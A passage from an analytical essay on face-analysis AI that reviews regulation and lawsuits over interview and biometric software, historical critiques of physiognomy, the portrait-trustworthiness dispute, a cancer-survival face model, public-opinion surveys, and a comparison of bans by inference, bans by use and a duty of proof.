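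The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, it warned that companies may be breaking the law if they make claims about the accuracy or fairness of biometric technology without evidence. A company that sells "personality" scores while measuring camera angles would be an obvious target. The statement's definition of biometric information includes images of a person's face and data derived from them, if these could reasonably identify the person, so it depends less on a particular kind of scan than the Illinois law does.

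The FTC has used the same principle against sellers of face recognition. In January 2025, it finalised an order against IntelliVision, which had claimed that its software was free of gender and racial bias. The case concerned software for identifying people, not judging them, but a regulator could also ask a company to prove its claim that its software measures conscientiousness.

### Complaints and lawsuits over interview software

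Interview software has already led to disputes, several involving HireVue. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the FTC that HireVue's face-based assessments were unfair and deceptive. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It said its own research had found that visual analysis added little to what it could learn from applicants' words.

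That explanation doesn't depend on the law. If the face added little to the prediction, the company was facing legal and public criticism for almost no benefit. But applicants whom the software had already assessed could still sue, and in *Deyerler v. HireVue* (2024), a federal court in Illinois let claims under the state's biometric privacy law go ahead.

Massachusetts has a much older kind of rule, which bans employers from using lie detectors on job applicants and requires job applications to say so. In *Baker v. CVS Health* (2024), an applicant alleged that the pharmacy chain had used HireVue interviews, with software that analysed facial expressions, to judge candidates' honesty. The court refused to dismiss the case, and the parties later settled. Whether a law like this applies depends mainly on what the employer is trying to find out, and much less on which cues the software uses.

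In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in Colorado on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for promotion after a HireVue interview. The complaint was mainly about how well automated speech recognition worked for her, and both companies denied the allegations. The case shows that people can still be judged by how they come across on video after facial analysis is removed.

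These cases concern consent, lie-detector rules and access for disabled people. None of the court decisions described here settled whether a score based on a person's face measured what its seller claimed.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations in October 2022 against relying on immature "emotion analysis" technology, which uses signs such as facial expressions and eye movements. It said it had not yet seen such technology develop in a way that met data-protection requirements. The warning did not ban the technology, but it drew on the existing duty to use personal data fairly, so it could also apply to personality scores.

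South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI. This category includes systems that evaluate people in ways that significantly affect their rights, such as in hiring. As with the EU's hiring rules, whether these duties apply depends on the decision being made, not on which part of a photo influenced it.

### What Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft limited its products before most of these rules applied. In June 2022, it announced that its face-analysis service would stop inferring emotions, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. New customers lost these features immediately, and existing ones had a year to stop using them. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are and the difficulty of inferring them across regions and groups of people.

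Microsoft withdrew both doubtful inferences, such as emotions, and detection of visible features, such as beards. That makes some misuse harder but also removes tools for finding hidden cues. An auditor checking whether a personality score depends on smiling needs a way to measure smiles in thousands of photos. Microsoft kept detection of glasses, head angle, blur and exposure, so its service could still measure several of the cues that audits of face-judging models have found.

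## What does the history justify in governance, and what does it not?

Stark and Hutson want American lawmakers to go well beyond the EU's bans and abolish "physiognomic AI". They define it as the use of software to infer or rank people's body composition, protected class status, perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes from their physical or behavioural characteristics. Protected class status means belonging to a group that discrimination law protects, such as a race or a sex. The characteristics include voice, gait and heart rate as well as the face. Because the definition includes behaviour, it covers models that rely on smiles as well as those that rely on jaw shape.

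It also covers software that few people would call physiognomy. American employment law protects workers aged 40 and over, so a program that estimates age from a photo arguably infers protected class status. Stark and Hutson acknowledge in a footnote that they group seemingly harmless technologies with harmful ones. They argue that many common technologies also rely on physiognomic principles, and that AI has only made this easier to see.

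They propose that legislators declare physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive in itself, so that regulators would not have to prove that each product fails. Legislators could also add it to the practices that biometric privacy laws prohibit, or ban it in places open to the public, such as hotels and theatres. A 2020 bill in Washington State would have banned "artificial intelligence-enabled profiling" in such places and in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care.

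American law has older precedents too. Stark and Hutson list state and local rules that treat phrenology like fortune-telling. Azusa, California, for example, bars people from practising phrenology for a fee. Such rules restrict selling readings but leave people free to study phrenology or believe in it.

Stark and Hutson reject milder safeguards such as consent and human review. They argue that if officials measured people's skulls with callipers, giving each official a supervisor would not solve the problem. They make four arguments from history, some of which would no longer hold if a future model passed every audit.

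### A bad pedigree

Stark and Hutson describe many AI products as extensions of racist pseudoscience. On its own, this is a weak reason for a ban, because the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Galton and Pearson, who promoted eugenics, also developed the statistics of correlation. Leuner and Rasmussen used correlations to look for hidden cues, and the method's link to eugenics is not a reason to reject their audits.

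Andrews and colleagues make a better argument, which is that modern researchers have inherited a mistake from Galton and Pearson. Galton wanted to gather as many facts as possible without any theory, and Pearson thought speculating about causes would only hold back the study of heredity. Andrews and colleagues see the same attitude in Wu and Zhang's claim that their crime classifier was free of human bias. But people had chosen the photos and decided who counted as a criminal, so the data already contained their assumptions.

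An auditor can use this version of the argument to decide what to look for. It no longer applies to a model once its makers have stated and tested their assumptions.

### A record of failure

A regulator can reasonably be sceptical of the next claim that faces reveal character or criminality. Goring found little connection between convicts' features and their crimes, psychologists found Blackford's signs useless for hiring, and the recent crime classifiers had confounds that could explain their results.

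Suppose only one in 20 such claims is true. An ordinary test on new photos from the same source passes 90% of the true claims and, because of hidden cues, 20% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 45 true ones and 190 false ones pass, so a claim that passes has only a 19% chance of being true. If a stricter audit still passes 90% of the true claims but only 2% of the false ones, that chance rises to 70%. These figures are invented, but they show how past failures can justify a higher standard of evidence without ruling out any claim in advance.

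The record is also too mixed to call simply a "failure". Controls often weakened a result without eliminating it, as with the correlation of 0.22 between political views and predictions from standardised photographs. Stark and Hutson write that such technologies are "no better at prediction than random number generators", which is wrong about some of the models they cite, such as Kosinski's politics classifier.

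Defenders of these models can fairly say that Lavater judged people whose reputations he already knew, while modern researchers test their models on people who were not in the training data. Andrews and colleagues accept that the models are accurate on new photos and that this shows a real pattern, but they point out that the pattern can come from how researchers collected and labelled the data, as it could with the mugshots.

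Andrews and colleagues argue that anyone who acts on a model's output in effect accepts a causal explanation. In one of their examples, a bank follows a model that recommends refusing loans to Black applicants. The bank then acts as if something about the applicants made them less likely to repay, when the real cause may be its own past refusals.

This is too strong as a general rule. Someone can take an umbrella because the barometer has fallen without believing that barometers cause rain. But they are relying on the connection between the two still holding, and an employer who buys personality scores relies on a similar connection. If the scores depend on camera angle, that connection may disappear once applicants learn which angles score well.

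### Adoption before testing

Blackford's system had been popular with businesses for about eight years when Paterson and Ludgate tested it. Stark and Hutson write that millions of people have gone through automated interviews from companies like HireVue, which later dropped facial analysis. According to a McGill University essay on "neo-physiognomy", such a tool needs only to look as if it works, not to be accurate.

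This pattern is a good reason to require evidence that a product works before it goes on sale. Otherwise, its errors harm rejected applicants while researchers are still finding out whether it works. However, the pattern may be less common than it seems, because history books are unlikely to mention systems that companies tested and quietly dropped.

Passing every audit would address most of this concern, but only for the model version and population tested. The Russian personality model, for example, gave male business graduates on LinkedIn a very different pattern of traits than it gave Russian men. A duty to test should therefore include retesting after major changes.

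### Harm from accurate scores

Lichtenberg feared that physiognomy would lead people to hang children for crimes they had not yet committed. Making a model more accurate doesn't address that fear, and it can make some harms worse. For example, a hostile government can find more gay people with a model that detects sexual orientation more accurately.

Accurate predictions can also be unfair to individuals. Suppose audits show that 30% of people with a certain facial score later steal from their employers, compared with 10% of everyone else. An employer who rejects everyone with that score turns away 70 people who would not steal for every 30 who would. Those 70 are rejected for a feature they may be unable to change.

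But this objection would go too far if it ruled out every prediction about groups. Doctors screen older people for cancer, although most of them don't have it. Screening is meant to help the people it singles out, while an employer who rejects applicants because of their faces harms them. The argument therefore supports banning particular uses of face analysis, and banning its use to infer traits that are dangerous to expose, more than it supports banning all face analysis.

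Of the four arguments, only this one would apply in full to a model that passed every audit. Stark and Hutson hold that reliable judgments of character from appearance are both unjust and "epistemologically impossible". A model that made such judgments reliably would refute the claim that they are impossible, but not the claim that they are unjust.

### Research as a warning

Wang and Kosinski presented their work partly as a warning, and a ban on such research could leave the public unaware of what companies and governments can do. A ban could also prevent audits like those of Leuner and Rasmussen, who had to train their own classifiers to test for hidden cues.

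Andrews and colleagues reply that companies have seized on such studies despite the warnings. Lawmakers can address both points by banning sale and use while exempting research, as the EU does. Researchers can also publish their findings without releasing a working model. Andrews and colleagues recommend better research standards, oversight and reviewing, which are much milder measures than abolition.

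### Trustworthiness in old portraits

A dispute about paintings shows how easily people can mistake an impression of a trait for the trait itself. *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe* (Safra, Chevallier and colleagues, 2020) used a program that estimates how trustworthy a face would look to people, based on muscle movements such as those in a smile. The scores rose between 1500 and 2000 in 1,962 paintings from the National Portrait Gallery and in a second collection. The original paper called this a rise in "trustworthiness" that paralleled the decline of violence and the growth of democratic values.

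*Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (Spanton and Guest, 2022) objected that looking trustworthy is different from behaving well, since people also smile when they are uncomfortable or lying. The program was also a poor measure of how trustworthy people look, and its ratings of real faces had a correlation of only 0.22 with people's ratings. Its training faces were all computer-generated and white. Few people could afford a portrait, so the sitters are poor evidence about everyone else.

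Spanton and Guest call the program a direct example of physiognomy. That description fits the paper's original wording better than its method. Quillette's *Time and perceptions of trustworthiness* (2020) defended the study as an innovative way to examine whether people had come to trust one another more. Portrait sitters could choose how to appear, so a fashion for looking trustworthy might show what their society valued.

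*Author Correction* (Safra, Chevallier and colleagues, 2022) changed "trustworthiness" to "perceived trustworthiness" and removed the abstract's comparison with violence and democracy. It also states that the program doesn't measure anyone's actual trustworthiness.

Even the trend in looks is uncertain. In *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust*, Guillou, Safra and Baumard (2023) found an upward trend across 966 portraits of European sovereigns and their spouses, but none across 2,291 portraits from Versailles. The rise among the sovereigns was small, about 0.13 standard deviations per 114 years.

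### Face analysis in cancer care

Medicine is the hardest case for a general ban. *Single photo predicts your chances of surviving cancer treatment* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, trained a model called FAHR-Face on more than 42 million photos. They used it to build one tool that estimates biological age and another that predicts cancer patients' survival.

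According to a Chinese news report, *仅凭面部照片就能预测癌症患者死亡风险？* (南, 2026), radiotherapy patients who looked at least five years older than they were had a 21% higher risk of death than other patients over an average of four years. Those who looked at least five years younger had a 17% lower risk. If 40 of every 100 other patients died in that time, about 46 to 48 of every 100 older-looking patients would. That difference could be useful alongside other tests, but it doesn't show which patients will die.

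The survival tool separated patients more sharply. EconoTimes' *Face-Photo AI Model Sorts Cancer Patients by Survival Risk in Study* (2026) reports that in an earlier manuscript, the highest-risk group died at 3.22 times the rate of the lowest-risk group after adjustments. The difference would look smaller if the highest-risk group were compared with the average patient.

These scores differ from a trustworthiness score mainly in the label. Whether a patient died doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of their face, while the portrait program learned only to predict impressions. A connection between faces and survival is also plausible, because illness and habits can change a face as well as shorten a life. 南 reports that people who smoked, drank heavily or used drugs tended to have older-looking faces. Temporary signs of illness are useful to a doctor too, so the signal doesn't have to come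 from the stable shape of the face.

Medical models can still have the problems that audits found elsewhere. *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared photos of cancer patients with photos of other people from a public dataset. A network could succeed by recognising which source a photo came from, as with Hashemi and Hall's mugshots.

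*Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* reports that an earlier model, FaceAge, was trained on 58,851 healthy people and then tested on 4,906 cancer patients. *Skin aging* reports that the patients looked 4.79 years older than they were, on average. Differences between the patients' photos and the healthy people's photos might explain part of that gap. The survival results compare patients with one another, which largely avoids the problem if the hospital photographed them all in the same way.

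Other cues may have nothing to do with health. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, a study of lung-cancer patients, did not account for cosmetic procedures or sun exposure. Most of its patients were White, so the results may not hold for other groups.

A medical label can also be wrong. Andrews and colleagues looked at the "autistic" faces printed in Kabir and colleagues' study and concluded that all of them showed people with chromosomal disorders. A classifier trained on such photos would learn to recognise those disorders instead of autism.

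How a score is used matters as much as its validity. FAHR-Face is meant to help doctors judge who can withstand intensive treatment. But if doctors withheld treatment from patients with poor scores, some might die sooner as a result, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. An insurer could also harm patients by using a valid score to refuse them cover.

Early adoption happens in medicine too. *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death* (Rice, 2026) reports that the public can already try one of the tools with a selfie, although experts warn that the technology isn't ready for clinical use.

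### What the public thinks

*What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,745 online workers about an imaginary company that analyses portraits for either advertising or hiring. On average, participants rejected inferences about intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability in both settings. They were more accepting of inferences about visible features, but mainly in advertising. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), the average rating for inferring skin colour was 2.88 in advertising and 4.19 in hiring.

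The participants' reasons are more useful to a lawmaker than their ratings. Among the objections to inferring traits such as intelligence in hiring, 75% were that AI cannot tell these from a face, and only 6% concerned harm. One participant compared the idea to phrenology. Among the objections to using visible features in hiring, half were that the feature was irrelevant, and another 21% concerned harm. Good evidence of accuracy might therefore change many people's minds about personality scores, but would do little to answer objections to judging applicants by skin colour.

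In *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI*, Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) asked similar questions of 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States. Participants in all four countries tended to oppose inferences about intelligence and trustworthiness, but they disagreed widely about inferences of beauty and skin colour. Japanese participants were the most critical and Kenyans the most accepting. Opposition was again stronger in hiring than in advertising.

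The second study's samples matched each country's population by age group and gender, but included only people who take online surveys. Neither study asked about medical uses or laws. The results show that many people think trait inferences are unjustified, but not whether they want them banned.

### Three policies and their errors

One possible law would ban software from inferring character, political views, sexual orientation or criminality from a face, but would still allow it to infer health. A second would ban face scores in hiring, policing, lending and insurance, whatever trait they are meant to measure. A third would allow any face score once the seller has proved that it measures what it is named after and disclosed the cues that affect it.

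| Product and use | Ban by inference | Ban by use | Duty of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Personality" score based on smiles, for hiring | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked if the audit detects the problem |
| The same score, renamed "perceived warmth", for hiring | Possibly allowed | Blocked | Allowed if it matches people's impressions |
| Accurate sexual-orientation classifier, for police | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
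| The same classifier, as a phone app | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Valid survival score, for cancer doctors | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed after testing |
| The same survival score, for insurers | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

A ban by inference is the only one of the three that stops the phone app. But sellers can evade it by renaming a score or choosing a trait that isn't on the list. Stark and Hutson's broader definition would close many of these gaps, but it could block medical tools that estimate age.

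A ban based on use avoids arguments about what a score is called. It would be hard to enforce against a manager who privately shows a chatbot two photos. It would also block a face score that was fairer than a human interviewer. Stark and Hutson dismiss that possibility, partly because phrenologists also believed they were removing bias from the courts. The phrenologists' mistake doesn't prove that every such attempt will fail, but nobody has yet shown that a face score makes hiring fairer.

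A duty of proof would let doctors use a valid survival score, but it would also let the police buy an accurate classifier of sexual orientation. Some worthless products would pass by luck. If 20 worthless products each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to register every test in advance and report the failures. For criminality, the duty would work as a ban, because nobody has an independent measure of a person's tendency to commit crimes.

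The score's new name, "perceived warmth", may be accurate, as "perceived trustworthiness" was for the portraits, but an employer could still treat the score as a measure of character. The seller should therefore have to prove that the score is valid for the decision it will inform.

Stark and Hutson object that asking for proof would force regulators to fight over one product after another and would give developers more power. This is a serious problem if products can stay on sale until a regulator proves that they don't work. It is much less serious if sellers must first prove that their products work, because a product without good evidence would never reach the market.

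Lawmakers can also combine the three policies. They could ban the inferences and uses that would be harmful even if the model were accurate, and require proof for everything else. An insurer then couldn't use the survival score, and a hospital could use it only after tests on patients like its own.
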